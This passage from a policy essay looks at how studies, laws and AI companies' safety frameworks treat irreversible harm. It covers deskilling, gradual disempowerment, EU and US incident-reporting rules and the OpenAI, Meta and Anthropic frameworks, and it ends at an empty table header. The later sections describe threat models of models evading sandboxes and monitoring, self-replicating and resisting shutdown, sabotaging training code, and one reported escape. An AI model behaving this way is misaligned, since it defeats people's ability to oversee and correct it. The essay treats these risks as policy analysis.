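The two studies could be reconciled if doctors in both countries lost some skill, but less than the Polish estimate suggests. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise in the odds of finding a growth. The Norwegian doctors also each performed only 69 to 312 colonoscopies with AI, so the trial can't show what ten years of use would do. An editorial on a third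 study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets that study's data as a sign that doctors learn from the AI.

Dependence can also form when beginners never learn the skills they need to replace retiring experts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects learning among 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two tasks. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

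The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports it as 17 per cent. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. The largest gap was in debugging, which is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code need to recognise when it is wrong.

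Results seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, close to the average for the group without AI. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners anyway. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, whereas professionals learn over months or years. In early trials, about a third of the people told to work without AI still used it, and about a quarter did so in a second trial with stricter warnings.

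Other studies find a similar pattern. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they lost it, and they asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice were associated with slower improvement, except among those linked to teams in elite competitions. Neither result proves that AI caused the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, because controlled experiments are too small and companies' usage records don't show what users can do alone.

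### Institutions that no longer need workers

If the benefits office stops needing caseworkers, they can still vote, and most other employers still need people. Kulveit and colleagues consider what would happen if nearly every institution stopped needing human labour. They call the result *gradual disempowerment*, a loss of human influence that can happen without a coup or an AI system disobeying its instructions.

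Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need employees, who also spend their wages as customers. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, wages would shrink, and people would lose both their bargaining power and much of their influence as buyers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which can pay less attention to their citizens because they live on income such as oil revenue and don't need citizens' taxes.

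The government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Governments and companies that kept people in charge might also lose to competitors that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. They also think nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

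The argument holds only if AI replaces nearly all human work and institutions treat people well largely because they need their work. The second condition is hard to test, because the apparent counterexamples don't show how an institution would behave if it needed no human labour. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, but pensioners' votes matter because working officials count them and soldiers respect the result. Norway has remained a democracy despite large oil revenues, but it still needs Norwegians to run its government.

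The argument also requires people to fail to stop the process while they still can. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) concentrates his criticism on this assumption. He considers the scenario too *technologically deterministic*: it treats technology as developing by its own logic and society as merely reacting. All of its feedback loops make the problem worse, and people move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects political movements, conflict and different rates of adoption across countries, any of which could divert or reverse the process. People may also react before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can start a run on it.

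This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But they don't explain when resistance would succeed, though history contains plenty of it. Jedlička shows that other outcomes are possible, but not that they are likely. Opposition has a much better chance while institutions still need people, which is also when the harm is hardest to demonstrate. Dockworkers, for example, can win a strike because ships need unloading, and they would lose that power if machines could do the job.

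### Lost skills that came back

In 1998 the US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. The academy resumed teaching it in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could interfere with satellite systems.

The Navy's return to celestial navigation was fairly easy because other people had kept the skill alive. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, since its students needed it for their licences. Astronomers still published the yearly tables that navigators use, and textbooks explained the method. A sextant, which measures the height of a star above the horizon, is also very cheap compared with a warship. The Navy could also keep using satellite navigation, with the older method as a fallback.

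Equipment can be harder to bring back. In 2010 the United States shut down Loran-C, a network of ground-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft had used for navigation. A 2018 law called for a ground-based backup for satellite time signals within two years if Congress funded it, but the deadline passed without one. Even with a large budget, American engineers needed several years to remake the warhead material Fogbank after its original plant was gone.

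Having anyone left who can teach a skill matters more than how many teachers are left. Suppose each experienced caseworker can train two recruits a year, who can then train others, so the trained staff triples annually. Starting with 40 caseworkers, the benefits office would get back to 400 in just over two years. Starting with four, it would need just over four years. With none, it would have to find teachers elsewhere or work from old manuals. Keeping a few people in practice is therefore an inexpensive way to protect the office's ability to recover, and the experts cited by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI for doctors too.

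### Signs that dependence is becoming irreversible

Even a two-year recovery is too slow if claimants will run out of food within a month. On that time scale, the office's dependence is practically irreversible.

One warning sign of dependence is that nobody has tested the plan for working without AI. The plan may assume that staff remember procedures they haven't used for years. An office could test it by switching the system off for a day, although a successful day wouldn't show that staff could cope with a month without it. If managers refuse to try even a day because they fear the consequences, the dependence is probably already serious.

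A lack of trained staff is easy to miss because job titles can stay the same. An office may still employ 100 caseworkers, but if they have spent years only approving the AI system's decisions, few may be able to decide a difficult claim themselves. A better measure than headcount is how many people have done the whole task without AI in the past year, and how many of them will still work there in five years.

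Withdrawing from an AI system is even harder when there is no other supplier. Two companies that appear to compete may build their products on the same AI model, so a fault in that model would disable both. An independent supplier lets the office replace a system that fails or becomes too expensive, but if the office decides that AI should not judge claims at all, it still needs people who know how to judge them.

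## How AI laws define irreversible harm

A claimant wrongly refused benefits may win the money on appeal, but it won't bring back her home if her landlord has evicted her in the meantime. Under human rights standards, harm is *irremediable* when a later remedy can't put it right. Lawmakers have included similar ideas in their AI rules, usually under other names.

### Human rights standards

The term comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which John Ruggie annexed to his March 2011 report for the UN (The World and Japan Database, 2011). Under their official commentary, quoted in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects. Irremediable character is any limit on restoring victims to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in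 before. Money counts as a remedy only as far as it can restore them, so a payment might remedy an eviction if the victim can rent a similar home nearby.

Permanence is part of severity under these principles, whereas Sunstein and OpenAI treat the two separately. A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe and with those that delay would make irremediable. Suppose the benefits office has paid 1,000 people a few days late and is about to cause one eviction. It can correct the late payments as easily next month as today, so the eviction should probably come first, even though it affects only one person.

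The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU), opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. According to the treaty's explanatory report, governments must make sure that those responsible for AI systems consider the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 of the treaty refers to the severity and probability of potential impacts. HUDERIA, a non-binding method that the organisation's AI committee adopted for assessing these risks, explicitly includes the reversibility of a harm, as well as its scale, scope and probability.

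### Easily reversible outcomes in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on *high-risk* systems. Many are listed in Annex III, including systems that decide who gets public benefits. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add new uses to the list after considering factors including whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical solutions available. Under the same clause of Article 7, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, an outcome with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible.

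This rule stops a company from arguing that its system is harmless because anyone it treats unfairly can appeal. But it does little to help the Commission choose between systems. *Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Nearly every candidate can therefore cause harm that the Act treats as hard to reverse, whether that harm is a week's illness or a death. This means the discrimination problem arises here too.

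*Article 7 Amendments to Annex III* also requires the Commission to consider whether people can realistically opt out of the system's outcome, and whether they have much less power than the organisation using it. These two factors are closer to political irreversibility, because someone who can't opt out and has little power will find it harder to get a bad decision changed. Neither factor covers the benefits office's own dependence on its software, which could trap the minister as well as the claimants.

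### When damage to infrastructure is irreversible

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines four kinds of serious incident, and the word "irreversible" appears in only one of them, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible, whereas environmental agreements often call for precautions against damage that is serious or irreversible.

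The Act doesn't define "irreversible". In September 2025 the Commission published a draft explanation for consultation, which it announced in European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). According to the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, companies should consider whether a disruption has any of these effects:

- It makes it necessary to rebuild physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available.
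- It contaminates water, soil or air.
- It destroys or corrupts essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably restore.
- It permanently disables a critical point in a network, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace.
- It destroys a satellite whose replacement would typically take years.

Most of these are cases of practical irreversibility, so the same attack can be irreversible for one victim but not another. The outcome may depend on whether a utility kept a spare transformer or a hospital kept a working backup of its files.

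The item on contamination is less satisfactory because it doesn't say how long the contamination must last. Smoke that disperses by evening contaminates the air, but hardly anyone would call that contamination irreversible. The Commission could fix this by asking how long the contamination would last and whether anyone could clean it up sooner.

Under the draft, a temporary injury can count as serious harm to health, and so can any condition that puts someone in hospital. Permanence is one of several factors in deciding whether damage to property or the environment is serious, and it is a strict requirement only for infrastructure. A week-long blackout that ended with every power station working again would not meet the infrastructure definition, though a company might have to report it because people died or property was badly damaged.

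A company must report an irreversible disruption within two days of becoming aware of it, which may be too soon to know whether anyone can repair the damage. The Commission says a company that isn't sure should submit an initial report. This is sensible, but it means that a report in the first two days may be based only on the possibility that the damage is irreversible.

The same two-day deadline applies to a *widespread infringement*, which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. The draft's examples of these interests include the functioning of democratic institutions. This is the closest that Article 73 comes to political harm, and it does not require the harm to be irreversible. The infringement must also be a serious incident in its own right, and slow changes may never produce one. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent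 AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one failure, and argues that it should also cover harm that builds up over several events or arises when AI systems interact. Even that change might not cover the benefits office, which loses its caseworkers over seven years without anything going wrong.

The Commission consulted on the draft until 7 November 2025 and planned to publish a final version. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted it. Spain's AI supervisor has published its own guide to reporting serious incidents, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

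It is also unclear when the duty to report will have much effect. In July 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. These amendments postponed the high-risk classification rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, as Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty. If both sources are right, the duty is already in force but will probably have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

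### The EU's code for the most capable models

Separate rules apply to *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, which are broadly the most capable models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary to sign. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter.

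The Code defines irreversibility more clearly than any of the other documents. A risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse" if it would create "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate", or permanent changes. This covers harms that are irreversible in principle and harms that are irreversible only in practice. The definition applies whatever makes the harm last, so the deaths, the published virus method and the unremovable government could all qualify. It doesn't specify how much effort is extraordinary or how many years count as persistent, so companies are left to choose the T and B in q themselves.

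This definition has limited practical effect. To count as systemic, a risk must have three *essential characteristics*: it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Difficulty of reversal is one of six *contributing characteristics*, alongside others such as speed and the ability to set off other risks, so it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a risk to be systemic. The Code does not assign weights to the six, so two companies could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same risk.

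The drafters seem to have added reversibility after the first draft. That draft, from November 2024, sorted risks by features such as how fast they develop and how visible they are, but apparently had no separate entry for reversibility.

Companies must also assess four risks regardless of the risks' characteristics: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power is instead among the examples that companies must draw upon when they look for further risks. The definition could matter here, because a company that considered entrenched power nearly impossible to reverse would have a stronger reason to add it to the list. Adding a risk creates more work, because the company then has to run evaluations for it, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most of them.

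### Why a death has a longer deadline than a hacked server

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They start when the developer learns that its model was involved, which could be months after the harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, finds the same deadlines in the Commission's reporting template for these models.

| Deadline | What the model's involvement led to | Is the harm irreversible? |
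|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, usually in practice |
| 5 days | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Often no, but nobody can reliably recall stolen weights |
| 10 days | Death of a person | Yes, in principle |
| 15 days | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | Sometimes |

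A developer has twice as long to report a death as to report a breach that engineers might repair within days, so the reporting deadlines are not ordered by how permanent the harm is.

Whether the danger is continuing may explain the order better. Officials can do nothing for someone who has already died, but when a model helps to destroy a substation, people may still be without power, and officials who hear about it can send generators. After a breach, the attackers may still be inside the network or trying the same method elsewhere, so a quick warning can protect other companies.

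The likely origin of the deadlines supports this explanation. The AI Act's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, and the Code adds the five-day one. Under the 2017 regulation, manufacturers have 10 days to report a death but only two to report a serious threat to public health, which is defined partly by the possible need for prompt action. A faulty batch of pacemakers is such a threat because surgeons may be about to implant more of them.

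Continuing danger doesn't fully explain the deadlines. A chemical spill can poison people for weeks, yet it may fall under the 15-day deadline. A death may also be the first sign of a fault that will soon kill someone else. The requirement that an infrastructure disruption be irreversible is the least convincing part, since a hospital without power is in just as much danger if engineers can restore the supply in three days. Officials might even do more good then, by helping to shorten the blackout. If the aim is to deal with continuing danger, "serious and continuing disruption" would be a better test.

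The deadline for deaths may also be longer because it can be hard to tell whether a model was involved. A company can often see quickly that someone has stolen its files, but may need a week to establish whether a chatbot's advice contributed to an overdose. This would not explain why a company has only two days to report irreversible disruption, which can be just as hard to establish.

The deadline for reporting stolen weights recognises informational irreversibility, because a developer must report the theft even if nobody has yet misused the model. But it covers only unauthorised copying, including copying by the model itself. A developer can't recall weights it has published either, yet no reporting deadline applies to publication. The Code covers publication earlier, by including release strategies among the possible sources of risk that developers consider.

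After the first report, a developer must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken measures to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the related risks. A developer can therefore treat an incident involving a death as resolved, as any workable system must allow, but it could also treat a theft of model weights as resolved while the thieves are still running the model.

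### Incidents with no clear deadline

OpenAI's recent incidents show how much these rules depend on visible damage. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that nothing was stolen in the wiki incident and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. OpenAI filed a report anyway, but TNW notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without a concrete consequence. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on a separate incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company must report it.

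Whether a developer has released the model may matter too. TNW notes that the duties for general-purpose models begin once a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI had never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the attack also involved agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Release has little to do with how long a harm lasts, since a model that a company uses only internally could still leak another company's research.

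### Deaths and dollars in American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish frontier safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Its central concept is *catastrophic risk*, which it defines by the size of the harm. The term covers the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

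This definition does not depend on whether people can repair the damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.2 billion of equipment would qualify even if the owners replaced it all within a year. An attack that killed 40 people and injured nobody else would not qualify unless it also destroyed enough property.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also measures harm by casualties and money. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

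Thresholds like these are easier to apply than irreversibility, because a court can count deaths but would have to predict whether anyone will repair a harm. They also cover many of the worst physical harms, since mass deaths are irreversible in principle. But they are poorly suited to informational harm. In California, a theft of model weights becomes a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, by which time the thieves may have made hundreds of copies. The law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, so it addresses theft beforehand but not immediately afterward.

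California's reporting deadlines depend more on continuing danger than the EU's do, and they don't depend on whether the harm so far is permanent. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The three imagined cases from the beginning show how these rules differ.

| Case | Must developers assess the risk under the EU Code? | Code's deadline once it happens | California's SB 53 |
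|---|---|---|---|
| A model helps to make a virus that kills 10,000 people | Yes | 10 days | Covered |
| A user posts a model's method for making a virus more dangerous, and nobody has used it yet | Yes | None clearly applies | Developers must consider the risk, but probably need not report the post |
| A head of state uses AI to cancel elections and cannot be removed | Only if they identify it as a further systemic risk | 15 days if it breaches EU law protecting fundamental rights | Not covered unless it also causes enough deaths or damage in one of the listed ways |

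Political irreversibility has the weakest protection in the table, and the wider AI Act doesn't fill the gap because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Part of this weakness would remain under any reporting law. A developer can report a virus to a government that wants to stop it, but a report about a ruler who has taken control of the government would go to officials who work for him. Reporting to more than one government would help, because officials in another country might still act, but the best time to use these laws against a takeover is before it happens.

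## How AI companies' safety frameworks use irremediable harm

The laws leave developers a lot of freedom over which risks to test for. California requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks but doesn't specify how to rank them, and the EU's Code treats difficulty of reversal as one consideration among several. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses permanence more directly, as part of its test for which capabilities the company tracks.

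Under version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new and "instantaneous or irremediable". Capabilities that don't meet these criteria can go on a research list while OpenAI develops threat models and tests for them. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It judges whether a risk is net new by comparing it with the risk from tools available in about 2021.

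Whether a risk is on the tracked list matters more when testing time is short. The Decoder notes that version 2 followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said automation had helped the company strike a good balance.

### Harm that comes at once or has no remedy

An outcome meets OpenAI's fifth criterion if people feel its severe harms at once, or if those harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". The criterion therefore excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. A cyberattack that stopped payments across Europe would meet it even if every bank had its records back within a month. A benefits office's gradual loss of caseworkers would not meet it if retraining could restore the staff in two years. If nobody were left to train recruits, the loss would meet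 this criterion, though probably not the one for severity.

The word "feasible" means the criterion covers harms that are irreversible in practice as well as those that are irreversible in principle. But OpenAI doesn't specify a deadline (T) or a budget (B), the terms used in q. If an attack destroyed fifty large power transformers, manufacturers could eventually replace them. One evaluator might call that a feasible remedy, while another might disagree because people would be without reliable power for years.

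The word "inevitable" is harder to interpret. In human rights standards, harm is irremediable when nobody can restore the victims to their earlier position. Taken literally, OpenAI's sentence concerns a moment before the harm occurs, when something has gone wrong and nobody has a feasible way to stop severe harm from following. This would explain why speed and permanence share a criterion. In its announcement, OpenAI says the five criteria identify capabilities for which it is a priority to "prepare in advance". Preparation is valuable when harm comes too fast for people to react, and also when they could do nothing useful in response.

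The literal reading excludes some leaks of dangerous knowledge. When a user posts a method for making a virus more dangerous, the post causes no immediate deaths, and deaths aren't inevitable because readers may never use the method. The post therefore meets neither condition, even though nobody can withdraw it. An epidemic started with the method could meet both. OpenAI still tracks models that give such help because its threat model for biology covers attacks, but under that model the leak matters only as a step towards an attack.

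### Where the wording came from

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its criteria drew in part on Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, two months before OpenAI's revision. Meta's framework covered only outcomes that were plausible, catastrophic, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable", and its explanation of the last condition was nearly the same as OpenAI's.

Meta defined catastrophic outcomes as large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible, so permanence appears twice in its criteria. OpenAI replaced that definition with thresholds for deaths and financial losses. A $300 billion loss meets the financial threshold whether it is permanent or recovered within a year. OpenAI also required that a risk be measurable, which turned out to matter a great deal for nuclear weapons.

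Meta's criteria led it to focus on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological weapons. Its cybersecurity outcomes included fraud on a scale that would do widespread economic damage. A defrauded family feels the loss at once, but a bank could often refund the money, so fraud meets the criteria more easily as immediate harm than as permanent harm. Meta now uses a later document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, for its Muse models, so the 2025 wording isn't a guide to its current practice, though it does explain where OpenAI's criteria came from.

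### Which risks OpenAI tracks

Biological weapons meet the criterion most easily, because the deaths are irreversible in principle and an epidemic can spread faster than doctors can respond. In OpenAI's biological and chemical category, a model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI says, millions of people could die, "with few available societal safeguards".

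Cyberattacks qualify mainly because they are fast, since victims can usually rebuild their systems, as Maersk did after NotPetya. But OpenAI also describes a cyber capability that could do more lasting damage. If a model could carry out long operations by itself and get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, OpenAI might lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Its engineers would then struggle to fix problems they might not know about.

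AI self-improvement is different because faster research doesn't itself injure anybody, so OpenAI has to rely on the word "irremediable", which it softens to "potentially irremediable". One way a model can reach the Critical level is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. New dangers might then appear faster than the company could find and deal with them, and people might lose control of the AI system.

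Such a loss of control to an AI system would be a form of political irreversibility, and the framework covers it. The framework doesn't mention another form that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about, in which a few people take power using a model that obeys them perfectly. Self-improvement could help such a group too, by giving it sole access to systems far ahead of everyone else's. OpenAI's tests for self-improvement would give some warning of this, even though the company chose them for another reason.

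Several dangers that look at least as permanent are only on OpenAI's research list. One is nuclear weapons development. A nuclear explosion kills instantly and irreversibly, but OpenAI says it cannot fully study the development of these weapons outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, including the need for fissile material. Another is *autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability of a model to copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. If such a model spread widely, one surviving copy could be enough for it to spread again, as with a leaked file. OpenAI says its threat models for this danger aren't mature enough yet, and that it could move the capability to the tracked list later.

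In both cases, permanence doesn't count until OpenAI can describe and measure the risk, because a capability must meet all five criteria, however highly it scores on any one of them.

### When a rival releases a model first

If another company released a model that can help novices make biological weapons, and published its weights without adequate safeguards, nobody could recall those weights. OpenAI would still have reason to track biology, because its net-new criterion compares a risk with what people could do without any frontier AI, including the other company's model. But OpenAI could reduce the safeguards on its own models.

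Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that presented a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done, judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

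The reasoning resembles Shevlane and Dafoe's idea of counterfactual possession. If attackers already have an equivalent model, refusing to help them achieves less. But two models are rarely equivalent in every respect, and the second may be easier to use or better at explaining why an experiment failed. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could account for such differences, if the company tests for them before it weakens any safeguards.

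### The removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its Critical threshold described a model persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Version 2 does not include persuasion in its Tracked Categories or its Research Categories.

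OpenAI explains that the framework is for risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It doesn't say which criterion they fail, but it is probably severity, because the sentence refers to that definition. A party that won an election by manipulation and then cancelled the next one might rule for decades without killing thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A definition based on deaths and money can therefore miss such an outcome, however long it lasts.

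The other criteria are less decisive. OpenAI might have doubted that the risk was net new, because governments used propaganda long before 2021, but a model could hold millions of separate conversations at a cost no government could have matched then. Researchers can measure whether talking to a model changes someone's opinion, but they can't easily measure whether it would change the result of an election. Most of the harm from persuasion seems slow and at least partly repairable, since people can change their minds and vote differently next time. If the winner prevented the next vote, however, that outcome would be very hard to remedy, so the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion alone wouldn't exclude it.

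OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, which develops standards for recording where digital content came from, and has supported bills on the subject in Florida and California. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that persuasion needs a response from society but denies that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. This objection seems right about testing, because labeling a fabricated video may help viewers judge it but doesn't measure how persuasive the next model will be in conversation.

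### Manipulation returns in a second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements, including California's law and the EU's Code. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but the new document covers a different set of risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These match the four risks the Code requires developers to assess. Manipulation here includes election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes, so a legal duty led OpenAI to bring back much of what its own criteria had left out.

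This second framework's definition of systemic risk does not require the harm to be permanent. The definition includes foreseeable risks of severe harm and, as in California law, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. That monetary threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework, so the second framework can cover much smaller disasters. When OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it considers the scale and probability of the harm.

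OpenAI covers manipulation in less detail than the other three risks. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three, but says its work on manipulation is still at an early stage and calls its approach "exploratory". It describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. Most of the tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, but they describe abilities that an evaluator could look for, such as hiding flaws in software that expert reviewers miss.

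For many manipulation risks, OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to evaluations before it. A reasonable argument for this is that an influence operation depends on who runs it, whom they target and how they distribute what the model writes, and a laboratory test captures little of that. Investigators can also watch for real campaigns and close the accounts behind them.

Monitoring helps only if someone notices an influence campaign in time and can stop it. If investigators discover the campaign a week after an election, the winner may already be replacing judges. OpenAI can monitor its own service but not what people do with a model whose weights it has published, such as gpt-oss-120b. Testing that model's persuasive ability before release would have been more useful than planning to monitor its users afterwards.

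### A rewrite without a published replacement

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, as evidence grew that Astra might reach that level, the company said it needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as rewriting the framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had no monitoring running on the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

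OpenAI used the milder word "evolve" in its own post. It wanted the framework to unite safeguards across training and deployment and to suit the capabilities of future models. The post doesn't mention the five criteria, so it doesn't indicate whether OpenAI means to change them.

Two weeks later, with the expected update still not out, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and linked that decision to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. It wants to require a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptable, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still using the old levels in November, when it rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches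 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

So far, OpenAI has mostly changed when it checks a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. This is a sensible response to the Hugging Face breach, which happened before any release, but checking the same capabilities earlier would still leave out persuasion. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for version 2 by that date, so "instantaneous or irremediable" remains its latest stated criterion.

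### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3 in February 2026. The policy includes irreversibility in its threshold for high-stakes sabotage, though it doesn't generally require harms to be irreversible. The threshold concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Anthropic asks whether such systems could carry out sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

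A model that writes most of a company's code might hide a flaw in the software used to train its successors. The flaw would cause no immediate harm, and engineers could fix it if they found it. If they never did, every later model might inherit the problem. The lasting effect would be a higher risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI's wording covers poorly because the catastrophe is neither immediate nor inevitable.

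Anthropic also has a threshold for models that could automate research in fields where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power. This comes closer to covering the concentration of human power than anything on OpenAI's list of tracked categories. But the threshold concerns the speed and size of the disruption rather than its permanence, and a sudden shift in power could still be temporary.

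The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no reversibility criterion. The company selects capabilities based on the severe harm they could cause, and it added harmful manipulation in this version, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The contrast suggests that a company's definition of severe harm can determine whether it tests for political risks, before it considers how long the harm would last. It doesn't show that OpenAI dropped persuasion because of its permanence criterion, since both companies cited severity.

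| Company and framework | Wording on permanence | Kinds of irreversibility covered | Domains selected |
|---|---|---|---|
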